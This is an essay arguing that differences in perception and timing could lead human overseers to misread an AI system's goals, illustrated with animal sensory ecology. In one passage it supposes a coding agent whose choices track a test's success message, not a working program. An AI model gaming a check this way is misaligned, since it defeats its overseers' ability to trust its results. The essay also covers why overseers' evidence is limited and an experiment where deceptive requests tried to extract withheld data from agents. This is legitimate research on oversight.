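# How differences in perception and speed could make AI values hard for humans to read

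## Minds with different senses and speeds, and the question they raise about AI

Species differ in what they can sense. Bees see ultraviolet light and smell carbon dioxide, bats hear ultrasound, and birds have a magnetic compass (Chittka and Brockmann 2005, *Perception Space*). *Exploiting common senses* defines sensory ecology as the study of how animals acquire, process and use sensory information from their surroundings. The field matters to anyone trying to work out what an animal wants, because the animal may be acting on cues that the observer can't sense. People increasingly have to judge what AI systems are trying to do as well. These systems take in the world through channels quite unlike eyes and ears and work at different speeds from people, so people might misread them as they have often misread animals.

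Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), an Estonian-German biologist, gave the classic example of a creature with its own perceptual world, the tick. His *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934) describes how a mated female climbs a bush and waits at the tip of a twig. She has no eyes and, on his account, no hearing. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot, bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed the mammal and climbs back up. Nothing else about the mammal affects her behaviour, including everything by which a person would recognise it.

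Experimenters also gave ticks artificial membranes with fluids other than blood behind them. Once through the membrane, a tick drank any fluid of the right temperature. Its drinking depends on finding warm liquid under a skin, whether or not the liquid is blood. In a wood, blood is the only warm liquid under a skin, so someone watching ticks there would say that they want blood and would predict their behaviour correctly. It took an artificial set-up to show that they would drink other warm fluids too.

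Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that a creature, such as a tick, can sense and act on. He pictured it as a soap bubble around each animal. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he described the Umwelt as a piece cut out of the animal's surroundings, and wrote that those surroundings are only the human Umwelt. The person watching is therefore inside a bubble too. He also called it an illusion that other creatures deal with things in the same space and time as people do.

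Later research has complicated Uexküll's account of the tick. Long, Maskell and colleagues (2023) report in *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus* that ticks that lie in ambush also respond to carbon dioxide, infrared radiation and vibration, and that they cling to a passing host rather than dropping onto it, as Uexküll described. Butyric acid does attract females of the genus *Ixodes*, which fits his account. Long and colleagues also grew microbes from the skin glands of a deer and tested 31 strains on two species of tick. Ten strains made the ticks stay near, and ten others repelled them. Ticks vary by species, so some of these findings may not apply to the one Uexküll described. Still, his list of signals looks too short, even though he tried harder than almost anyone to understand the tick's perspective.

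The word Umwelt has two uses, and Uexküll did not always make clear which he meant. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) distinguishes them. In the study of behaviour, an Umwelt is the set of features that a species' body selects from its environment. In the other use, it is a private stream of experience, which outsiders can only imagine. The behavioural use is enough for the question about AI. It was also enough for Uexküll when he described the tick, since he recorded that she acts on the acid without asking how it smells to her.

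### How an AI agent takes in the world and acts

A present-day AI agent is a language model running in a loop with some tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software first combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the working folder into a single text, called the prompt. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are chunks of text, often parts of words, and gives the model an integer for each one. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and feeds the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting another tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool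 calls. Every model also has a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once, called its context window, and when a conversation nears this limit, the software replaces it with a shorter version.

Such an agent therefore has only text to work from when it repairs a program, namely the source code and whatever the commands print. The time a command took to run doesn't affect the model unless that text includes it.

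Models take in pictures and sound as tokens too. *How does Gemini process videos?*, a page that quotes Google's documentation as of April 2025, reports that Gemini samples one frame per second of video, at 258 tokens a frame, and uses 32 tokens for each second of sound. Google warned in the documentation that details of fast action might be lost. A ball that crosses the picture in half a second can fall between two frames, so the model gets no image of it. One frame per second was still the default in 2026, though by then Google had added a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load.

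The model gets its abilities from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Post-training refines the result. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and penalise others. This optimisation produces the model's internal features, which are the patterns that its layers come to respond to. Users then usually give the finished agent its goals in ordinary language, so people see human words going in and coming out, but nobody chose the many features in between.

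### Earlier uses of Umwelt for AI

Uexküll would probably have objected to attributing an Umwelt to such a system. He developed the idea in opposition to colleagues who regarded animals as machines, and he thought a machine only extended what people perceive and do, as a telescope or a lathe does. His successors have been less strict. Han and Sun (2025), in *Reinterpreting Uexküll's concept of Umwelt*, note that biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, now counts "technological artifacts" among the possible users of signs. In 2001 the theorist Claus Emmeche wrote an article on whether a robot has an Umwelt. According to Murdeshwar, he reached no firm answer, partly because a subjective world is so hard to establish from outside. Murdeshwar also reports that Tessa Leach defines an object's Umwelt far more broadly, as any impression the environment makes on it, including the feel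 of a floor under a robot's wheels. That definition seems too broad to be useful here, because it no longer distinguishes what a system acts on from everything else that touches it.

Other writers use "Umwelt" only in the behavioural sense and make narrower claims. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial neural networks have an Umwelt, and that their architecture, training data and learning objectives determine what it contains. A network trained to recognise dog breeds picks up different features of an image from one trained to detect tumours, and Bosch and colleagues see no sense in calling either the better model of the world. *Constructing the Umwelt* (2025) describes a driving system that internally represents a sparse set of cues relevant to driving, whereas other systems try to reconstruct the scene pixel by pixel. The paper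 compares this approach with the tick's sensitivity to butyric acid.

Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025), in *Situating AI Agents in their World*, turn the idea into a design. They gave each group of agents its own limited version of a shared document, a fictional pandemic briefing, and then used deceptive requests to try to extract a mortality figure that the public version left out. A conventional arrangement, in which the agents shared a conversation, leaked up to 83% of the time, and theirs never did. (In this case the engineers chose what each agent would receive, so nobody had to discover it afterwards.)

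Hart's *How AIs See Our World* comes closest to addressing how people should understand such systems. Hart describes researchers who processed dim photographs for a computer to interpret, keeping the visual noise that normal processing removes. The processed photographs had purple blotches that people would find ugly, but a computer could identify the poses of the people in them much better. Hart recommends "cognitive" empathy with AI systems, which means working out how things appear from their position without assuming that they have emotions.

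These works all concern perception, representation or design. None was written to show that people could misjudge a system's values, and that conclusion requires further argument.

### What counts as a value, and how an overseer can look for one

A system's values, as meant here, are whatever stable ordering of outcomes best explains its choices. Suppose an agent picks outcome A over B, and B over C. If it also picks A over C, and keeps doing so when someone rewords or shuffles the options, then A, B, C is a good candidate for that ordering. If its picks change with the wording, it may have no stable ordering. An agent that always takes the first option on a list will make some choices that fit an ordering of outcomes, but position on the list explains them better, so that ordering doesn't count as its values. A goal is an outcome that ranks high in the ordering and that the system acts to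 bring about.

The definition applies to the tick whether or not the tick feels or experiences anything, and it leaves open whether any AI system is conscious.

However, the observer has to write the list of outcomes. If the list has separate entries for blood and warm water, the observer will learn that the tick is indifferent between them. But if it has a single entry for two things that the animal tells apart, a perfectly steady preference can look like random choice, or like a preference for something else that happened to vary at the same time.

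An overseer is a person, perhaps helped by software, who must judge what an AI system is trying to do. The overseer can watch what the system does, ask it questions, or examine its internal states. Biologists studying an animal such as a tick must rely on its behaviour and physiology, because it can't answer questions. The overseer of an AI system seems to have much more evidence, since software can log every tool call, the model replies in fluent English, and its developers can read out every number inside it. But overseers differ in how much of this evidence they get. In Bolin's description of Codex, the user's machine receives a summary of the model's reasoning, and further reasoning content only in encrypted form.

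### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI can now be stated in four steps, in which "grain" refers to both perception and time. A system's perceptual grain is which differences in the world it can tell apart, and how finely. Its temporal grain is the set of timescales on which it takes in change, acts and plans.

1. AI systems perceive and act at a grain unlike ours.
2. Their goals come to range over what that grain picks out.
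3. An observer with a different grain cannot tell some of these goals apart, and fills the gap with human ones.
4. Asking the system, or looking inside it, does not fully close the gap.

If all four hold, an overseer can think a system has a goal it lacks, or miss one it has. This shows only that such misreading could happen, not that any existing system has strange or bad values.

Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever an automatic check passes. The check prints a success message, which the model receives as tokens. In training, success messages and working programs nearly always occur together, as warm liquid and blood do in a wood. An overseer who sees the agent produce one working program after another will say that it wants working programs, but its choices may track the message instead. This case is easy because the overseer can read the message too, and can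 set up a test in which the message appears and the program is broken. It therefore gives the argument little support without harder cases. The agent's choices might track a pattern spread over thousands of tokens, for which people have no word and so no reason to build a test. Or the pattern might unfold over hundreds of tool calls while the overseer is still reading the first few.

The argument needs both premises. If systems with very unusual inputs still ended up with human-like goals, the differences in perception and speed would be interesting but not a concern. If people could always find out a system's goals by asking the right question or inspecting its internals, those differences would only slow them down.

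It is well established that animal species differ in their senses and timing. A honeybee, for example, can detect the flicker of a gaming monitor that looks steady to a person. People's tendency to forget these differences is also well documented. *Through an animal's eye* (Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues, 2024) recalls the old belief that red capes provoke bulls, which do not perceive red, and points out that a tiger looks the colour of grass to the hoofed animals it hunts.

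Professional researchers can also overlook differences in perception. Those who train bees often use quinine solution as a punishment because it tastes bad and looks just like water to a person. But quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, so a bee may see a faint tint. A bee that seems to have learned the experimenter's rule might instead be avoiding the tinted drop. Brebner and colleagues looked at 22 recent papers that used quinine in visual learning tasks, and none mentioned the problem. It is unclear whether it spoiled any results. In control experiments, bees did not learn to avoid targets marked by a drop of quinine, and most of the 22 papers leave out the details of lighting and background needed to check.

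The claims about AI systems are less evenly supported. By design, models receive tokens and sampled frames and act in steps, and researchers can measure how far these units of perception and action differ from human ones. The idea that models' goals come to be defined in terms of those units is conjecture. It depends partly on an unresolved dispute over universality, the claim that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same internal representation of the world. The premise about observers is partly logical and partly psychological. If two goals produce exactly the same record, then by definition nobody can tell them apart by studying that record. Whether people then assume the goals are human ones is a question about people, and the animal cases show only that they have done so before.

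The animal evidence gives the least support to the claim that humans could question an AI and inspect its internals and still not fully understand its values. Biologists cannot question a tick, and they have never had access to an animal's nervous system as complete as a developer's access to a model's weights. Support for this claim has to come from research on AI systems.

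## Perceptual grain: what animals and AI systems can tell apart

One part of perceptual grain is reception, or which signals a creature picks up at all. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet light but not red. Another is resolution, or how finely the creature separates the signals it receives. Some hunting animals need very sharp eyes, but Bosch and colleagues point out that sharp vision could be too slow for an animal with a predator rushing at it. A third is the channel, the sense that brings the information in. A bat can learn from echoes that there is a wall ahead, whereas a person would usually see it.

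The remaining part is weighting, or which differences a creature treats as important. For *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) set out four trays beside streams and pools in western Mexico. Two polarised light strongly and two weakly, and one tray of each pair held water. Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, as happens when it reflects off smooth, dark surfaces, including water. Some species preferred the strongly polarising trays, while others chose trays by whether they held water or by their colour.

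### Mayflies on a dry road

People are almost blind to the polarisation of light, which made it hard to explain why mayflies lay their eggs on dry roads. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) watched six species beside a mountain creek near Budapest. The insects swarmed and mated above a dry road a few metres from the water, and the females laid their eggs on the asphalt, where none survive. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs.

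Someone who relied on human eyesight and saw mayflies laying eggs on a dry road would infer that they like roads. Mayflies normally lay their eggs on water, so entomologists' suggestion that swarms use roads as landmarks doesn't explain the egg-laying. The suggestion that wet roads shine like water doesn't explain it either, because this road was dry.

Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a patch ten centimetres square in 30 seconds. At the peak of one evening, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or aluminium foil. They also used a video camera to measure how strongly each surface polarised light.

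| Surface | Light polarised | What the mayflies did |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | Landed in large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Swarmed, mated and laid eggs |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | Landed in small numbers |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | Mostly stayed away |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | Mostly stayed away |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | Mostly stayed away |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | Mostly stayed away |

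The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, and the sheets were equally warm, so neither darkness nor warmth can explain the pattern. The direction of polarisation also mattered. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers carried it along slowly and kept it level, but mayflies ignored it when it was upright. A level sheet of plastic reflects horizontally polarised light, as water does.

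Light reflected from the road is more strongly horizontally polarised than light from the creek. Some light enters the water and comes back out vertically polarised, which weakens the horizontal polarisation, and ripples disturb it further. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it. A mayfly using this cue to find water would therefore be more attracted to the road than to the creek.

The mayflies' behaviour is easy to understand once someone has measured polarisation. It makes sense that they avoided the pale, rough patches of road, which polarised light less, and that a few square metres of plastic drew them away from the asphalt. A liking for roads would explain neither observation, and a liking for water would explain their behaviour at the creek but not on the road. Similarly, a liking for blood would explain why a tick drinks blood but not why it drinks other warm liquids.

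Not every insect that breeds in water responds to this cue. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues found that most of the dragonfly and damselfly species at their sites were not attracted to the polarising traps. An observer would have to find the relevant cue for each species.

### Tokens instead of letters

How a language model receives text depends on its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenisers learn their tokens from how often strings occur in text, and they differ between models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokeniser cuts "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's cut it into five.

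The integer that stands for a token doesn't show which letters the token contains. This is the usual explanation for why models famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Tokenising preserves the spelling, since software can turn the tokens back into the original text, but the integers don't reflect similarities between words. If "cat" and "cats" are each a single token, the model starts with two unrelated numbers and can learn only from training that they share three letters. The limit therefore comes more from how the text is encoded than from a loss of detail.

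In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving eight open-weight models English words and random strings of the same length. An English token held 3.2 characters on average and a random-string token only 1.9, so the random strings came closer to being spelled out. Only 25 of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and settings showed a reliable difference, but in 23 of those the random strings were easier, even though familiarity should have favoured the English words. Tokens therefore seem to matter for some tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that word length predicted failure in spelling puzzles better than the number of tokens did.

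Models that reason at length before answering can often get around the limit by spelling words out. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) asked models to find every difference between two patterns made of keyboard characters. GPT-4 scored 0.04 out of 1 and GPT-5 scored 0.98, but GPT-5 used about 6,600 tokens, compared with 79 for GPT-4.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model failed to detect something, so people who judge models by their answers can underestimate what those models can tell apart. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models how often a letter occurred in a word, and most did little better than chance. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In most layers, the probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of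 the time, even when the model answered wrongly. The last layers had suppressed the correct count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found much the same when models counted repeated words.

### What image models pick up

AI models can lose fine detail in images. *ResVision* (2026) examines the part of Qwen3.8 that turns each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token. The researchers gave it a pattern of fine stripes, and then the same pattern with light and dark swapped. After the first stage of processing, the distance between the two versions was 1.42 on a scale from 0 (the same) to 2 (opposite). In the final tokens, it was only 0.07. In a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, a model counted three. It counted four after the researchers enlarged the photograph, because the stripes then covered eight tokens instead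 of two.

But some counting errors arise after this stage. In another test, the researchers placed up to 20 small shapes in a strip covered by ten tokens. A simple classifier could always determine the number of shapes from the tokens, but the language model got every answer wrong when there were more shapes than tokens.

Systems that receive the same picture may also rely on different features of it. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly go by shape. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, favoured texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

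The usual measure in this test is shape bias:

shape bias = answers that match the shape ÷ answers that match either the shape or the texture

The score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a classifier could score high while recognising very little. The pictures also have problems. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background raised the score about as much as training classifiers on pictures with altered textures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from.

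How much a vision model relies on texture depends on its training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision models still relied mainly on texture, and that using language to guide their training moved them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reached a similar result by imitating how human vision develops. Developers can therefore bring a model's weighting of texture and shape closer to a person's without changing its camera.

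The closest machine counterpart to the mayfly's polarised light comes from an experiment that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice. For instance, they might take a picture of a dog, add faint patterns that classifiers associate with cats, and label it "cat". To a person, the altered photographs simply had the wrong labels, but a new classifier trained on them could recognise cats in ordinary photographs. The faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what is in them.

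Recent evidence about frontier models is less direct. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat people in their twenties and thirties at this task. The models cited the kinds of clues a person might mention, but those clues matched the models' verdicts better than they matched whether the portraits were actually AI-generated. The models may have used something in the pictures that they didn't name, but the study doesn't establish this, and changing the practice examples altered about a quarter of the verdicts.

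How well current models see compared with people depends on the task. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models and found them strong at recognising objects, counting and reading text in images, but less consistent at spatial reasoning. Other tests show large gaps between models and people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which requires looking over a picture repeatedly, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. On one set of questions, three models scored between 18% and 30% while two people averaged 67%, although the best model beat people on one type of item. Very few people took part in either comparison. A model might also fail such tests because it loses track of what it has already examined, so the scores don't measure perceptual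 grain alone.

### Grain, knowledge, attention and values

Knowledge can make up for a gap in perception, but knowing something is different from perceiving it. Kriska and colleagues know that asphalt polarises light, though they can't see the polarisation. Similarly, a model may have learned that "strawberry" contains three r's without working this out from its tokens.

Attention is about which of the available differences a system is using at a given moment. In one *ResVision* test, a model had to count 18 objects spread across 12 tokens. Its attention moved along the row for the first 15 counts and then stayed in one place. This kind of failure can occur even when the tokens contain all the information the model needs.

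Values concern what a system chooses among the things it can tell apart. After the evening's swarming, the Hungarian mayflies looked for somewhere to roost and settled on all the test surfaces alike. Polarisation no longer guided their choice, though their eyes had presumably not changed. A researcher who knew only what mayflies can detect could not have predicted this shift in behaviour.

Weighting is the hardest part to separate from values. The two differ in principle, since an image classifier may sort pictures by texture without preferring any texture to another, but an animal's choices reflect both. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, studied praying mantises infected with a worm that needs to reach water to breed. Infected mantises more often entered pools that strongly polarised light than a pool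 that barely did. More than 80% of the mantises that the researchers collected from asphalt roads carried the worm, compared with under 20% of those from trees. The worm might make a mantis more sensitive to polarisation, or it might make polarised light more attractive without changing the mantis's senses, and either change could lead the mantis onto the road.

### Two hard cases

A person with red-green colour blindness has a different perceptual grain from most people, yet friends seldom misread what that person wants, because few choices depend on telling red from green. When one does, such as picking ripe tomatoes, the friends probably know about the condition and can ask. A difference in grain therefore causes misreading only when it affects the choices in question and the observer overlooks it. Both were true of the mayflies before someone measured the polarisation.

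It is also easier to imagine perception that is coarser than our own than perception that is finer. Someone with full colour vision can get a rough idea of what a colour-blind person sees by looking at a photograph in which software has merged red and green. But to look at polarisation, Kriska and colleagues first had to suspect that it was important, and then convert it into colours and shades of grey.

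A text-only model receives input that people have already divided up. Writers have chosen which things deserve separate words, and an overseer can read the same text. The model's perceptual grain is therefore partly human, even though a tokeniser divides the text again. For text-only models, this weakens the argument's first premise, at least as far as perception is concerned, but it doesn't settle whether they also form human concepts and goals.

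But people don't put everything they perceive into writing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, stress that text leaves out gesture, tone of voice and the shared situation, so a model may mistake a threat for a neutral remark. They are more sceptical than most about what language models can understand, but this point doesn't depend on the rest of their view.

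In *TouchAI*, Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model's representations of textiles match human touch. Forty people felt pairs of fabrics hidden in a box and described how they differed. A computer system then tried to identify one of the fabrics by comparing the descriptions with the model's internal representations of 20 textiles. The match with human touch was good for silk satin but poor for cotton denim, possibly because people write more about how satin feels.

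## Temporal grain: five things meant by a fast or slow mind

People who call a mind fast or slow may mean any of five things:

- Detection speed is how rapidly something can change before the creature or system stops noticing the changes.
- The binding window is how long a stretch of input it combines into a single moment.
- Working speed is how fast it computes and acts.
- The planning horizon is how far ahead it plans.
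- Felt duration is how long a stretch of time seems to last, for a creature that has experiences.

Temporal grain covers all of these except felt duration, because the argument about AI doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Popular accounts of fast animals are mostly about felt duration, but they usually rely on measurements of detection speed.

### How the five come apart

People can see a light flicker at up to about 60 flashes a second. But they can't move in time with flashes faster than about 2.5 a second, or with sounds faster than about 7 to 10 a second, according to *An ecological approach to measuring synchronization abilities across the animal kingdom*. A drummer could see that a lamp was flashing 20 times a second but couldn't hit the drum on every flash.

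Binding also takes much longer than detection. At 60 flashes a second, a new flash arrives about every 17 milliseconds. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* gives 300 to 500 milliseconds as the time over which something seen persists and combines with what follows in awareness, roughly 18 to 30 times as long. Some researchers treat the two quantities as one. Jura (2019), in *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception*, sets the binding window equal to one second divided by the flicker threshold, which would give a person a window of only 17 milliseconds. Because this definition assumes that the two are linked, using it to compare species can't test whether they are.

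Planning horizons vary among animals that detect flicker about equally well, so flicker thresholds don't show how far ahead an animal can plan. Jason Schukraft collected thresholds for 70 species in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* Hermit crabs, people, migratory locusts and goldfish all have thresholds between 53 and 67 flashes a second, but of these only people make plans that span decades, such as thirty-year mortgages. How far ahead other animals can think is unsettled. *Time in mind* (2025) reviews findings that challenge the view that only humans use remembered events to imagine future ones.

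Working speed is easiest to separate from the rest in software. If a company moves a language model to chips that run twice as fast, the model can produce the same text in half the time, but it doesn't detect anything new or plan further ahead.

### Flicker vision in 237 species

The usual measure of detection speed in animals is the critical flicker fusion frequency, the rate in flashes per second (hertz) above which a flickering light looks steady. Schukraft describes two ways to find it. Researchers can reward a chicken with food for choosing a flickering window over a steady one, and raise the rate until the chicken can no longer tell them apart. They can also record the retina's electrical response to a flashing light. Behavioural tests often give lower values, because an eye may respond to flicker that the animal doesn't perceive. The threshold also falls in dim light, so researchers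 normally report the highest value they can get from a species.

Clinton Haarlem, Kevin Healy and colleagues compared thresholds for 237 species, from starfish to dragonflies, in the journal *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in 2026. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world” more quickly than others* (2026) reports that some insects and birds can detect more than 200 flashes a second. Thresholds were about twice as high in flying species as in species that don't fly. They were also higher in predators that chase fast prey than in animals whose food moves slowly or not at all, and generally higher in species active in bright light than in those from dark places or deep water. In water, small and manoeuvrable species tended to have higher thresholds than large ones.

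Haarlem and colleagues favour the explanation that fast vision takes energy, so it evolves only where an animal can use it. It helps a dragonfly track prey in mid-air but is no help to a starfish grazing on the seabed.

An animal's way of life is a much more reliable guide to how fast it sees than its kinship with other animals. In Schukraft's list, trout have a threshold of about 27 hertz and salmon 72, geckos have 20 and iguanas 80, and guinea pigs have 50 and ground squirrels 120.

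We don't need a theory of how time feels to see that these differences can cause misreading. Schukraft gives the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, a threshold of about 146 hertz. A flycatcher might avoid a corner of its aviary because a lamp there flickers 100 times a second. Its keeper, who sees a steady light, might conclude that the bird dislikes the perch. Haarlem warns that flickering artificial light could disturb hunting and navigation in species with fast eyes.

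### Whether fast eyes make time feel slow

Trinity College Dublin goes further in its announcement and says that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds". But Haarlem and colleagues compared flicker thresholds, so this claim infers felt duration from detection speed. Schukraft examined that inference in detail, because an animal might suffer more in a painful minute if the minute feels longer to it.

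Schukraft's case in favour starts from evolution. Natural selection should favour fast vision where an animal can do something useful with the extra information. If using that information takes a conscious decision, conscious experience would probably have to speed up as well. A ground squirrel that spots a predator must work out whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give, so it would benefit from subjectively more time to think. There is also some evidence that fast processing extends across the senses. The shortest gap at which people can tell which of two events came first is about the same for sight, hearing and touch.

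The flicker threshold can change without changing how long events seem to last. When someone dims the lights in a room, the threshold drops and a fly becomes harder to follow, but time doesn't seem to speed up and the fly's buzz keeps the same pitch. Fast reactions also don't require fast experience. A person pulls a hand off a hot stove before feeling the pain, and Schukraft suspects that much of the fastest animal behaviour, such as a hummingbird's corrections in flight, is unconscious too.

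Schukraft also discusses two experiments in which felt duration seemed to change while other measures of timing did not. People who see the same picture several times and then an unexpected one judge that the unexpected one lasted longer. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman (2007) played a sound or showed a flicker with the unexpected picture, and found that neither the pitch nor the flicker rate seemed to change. In the other experiment, Eagleman and colleagues dropped 20 people 31 metres in a controlled fall. The fallers judged that their falls had lasted 36% longer than other people's, but their ability to resolve rapidly alternating digits didn't improve. The fall experiment is weak evidence, since the sample was small and the fallers knew they were safe.

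However, a 2012 experiment by Hagura and colleagues suggests that felt duration and detection speed may change together in some circumstances. Just before making a quick reaching movement, people felt that pictures lasted longer and flicker was slower, and they detected more letters in a rapid series. Schukraft's last doubt is that there may be no single process that governs both flicker vision and how long a minute feels, because different brain regions appear to handle timing for different senses and for different lengths of time.

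Schukraft put the chance that flicker thresholds roughly track felt duration, even in ideal conditions, at about 40%. The figure is the product of two others. One is a 71% chance that species differ in felt duration at all. The other is a 55% chance that, if they do, flicker thresholds follow those differences in ideal conditions:

0.71 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39

"Ideal conditions" roughly means animals that live in bright places, rely heavily on sight and behave flexibly. Schukraft's figure for all conditions was 1% instead of 55%. These are one researcher's careful guesses, and almost half of the doubt is about whether felt duration differs between species at all.

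### Timescapes

Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth proposed in 2026 to stop ranking animals on a single scale of speed. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) describes their term, timescape, as the characteristic way a species organises, combines and revises what it perceives over time. They argue that flicker thresholds reveal little about this, even in humans.

*Time May Move Differently Through Animal Minds* describes a framework of five windows, each lasting between milliseconds and seconds. The synchronisation window is the time within which an animal combines signals into one percept. The revision window is how long later information can still change the perception of an earlier event, and the persistence window is how long a percept outlasts its cause. The other two are how long attention stays on something and how long one interpretation of an ambiguous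 scene lasts. The framework mostly subdivides the binding window from the list above.

Researchers can measure these windows with illusions. If a screen shows a dot in one place and then in another, a person may see a single moving dot. Mice see this motion across longer gaps than people do. When noise briefly interrupts a tone, people can hear the tone continue through the noise. Ground squirrels and starlings do too, but only when the interruption is much shorter. When an object flashes level with a moving one, both people and macaques see the flashed object lag behind, but the lag is smaller for macaques.

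The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time* reports that a species' results can also differ greatly from one such test to another. This is a good reason not to call a species simply fast or slow. It is weaker evidence about felt duration, because an illusion shows how a nervous system combines signals but not what the animal experiences.

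How an animal combines signals may matter more for understanding its behaviour. For instance, the blades of a wind turbine may blur for some birds. A person who can see the blades clearly might think a bird flew into them recklessly, when the bird never had a clear view of them.

### Time counted in tokens

A language model responds to the tokens it receives, and no new tokens arrive while it waits. Suppose one user answers its question after ten seconds and another gives the same answer after ten days. Unless the surrounding software adds the date, the model gets the same input in both cases and can't treat the delays differently. Without a clock, it can follow only token time, which is progress counted in tokens or steps.

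Token time is a poor measure of clock time. The number of tokens a model produces per second depends on the hardware and on how many other users it is serving. The length of a command's output also doesn't show how long the command ran. Recordings are a partial exception because longer ones take up more tokens, but their token count doesn't show how long the model has spent working on them.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how models cope with gaps in a conversation. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already looked something up and the user then asks a question that depends on it. The agent can answer from what it found earlier or look again. A share price may be out of date within seconds, but the radius of the Earth will not have changed. The researchers gave each conversation a short, a medium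 and a long gap before the final question and asked at least five people which response they would prefer. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed.

Their score averages two rates: how often a model looked again when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that guesses at random gets 50%. Without timestamps, models scored about the same. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The models could now read how much time had passed, but they often didn't act on it as a person would. Instructions in the prompt did little for most models, while further training on examples helped more.

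An observer who didn't know about the missing timestamps could easily misjudge such an agent. It may seem careless about the truth when it repeats yesterday's share price, or distrustful of its own work when it checks the radius of the Earth a second time.

### Asking agents to work for a set time

Newer agents can check a clock with a tool call, and some use it well. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming jobs and research projects. Each agent did each task three times, starting afresh each time with a different requested duration. The three durations for a task might be 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest in the study was 60 hours. The prompt asked the agent to work for the full period and do the task as well as it could. Every agent could check the time, and nothing prevented it from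 finishing early.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable typically took 1.8 times as long as the shortest time requested for a task, and usually stopped after about 0.3 times the longest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that it mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time the user requested. In a smaller experiment, they ran Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's, and found that most of the difference between the two depended on the model rather than the software.

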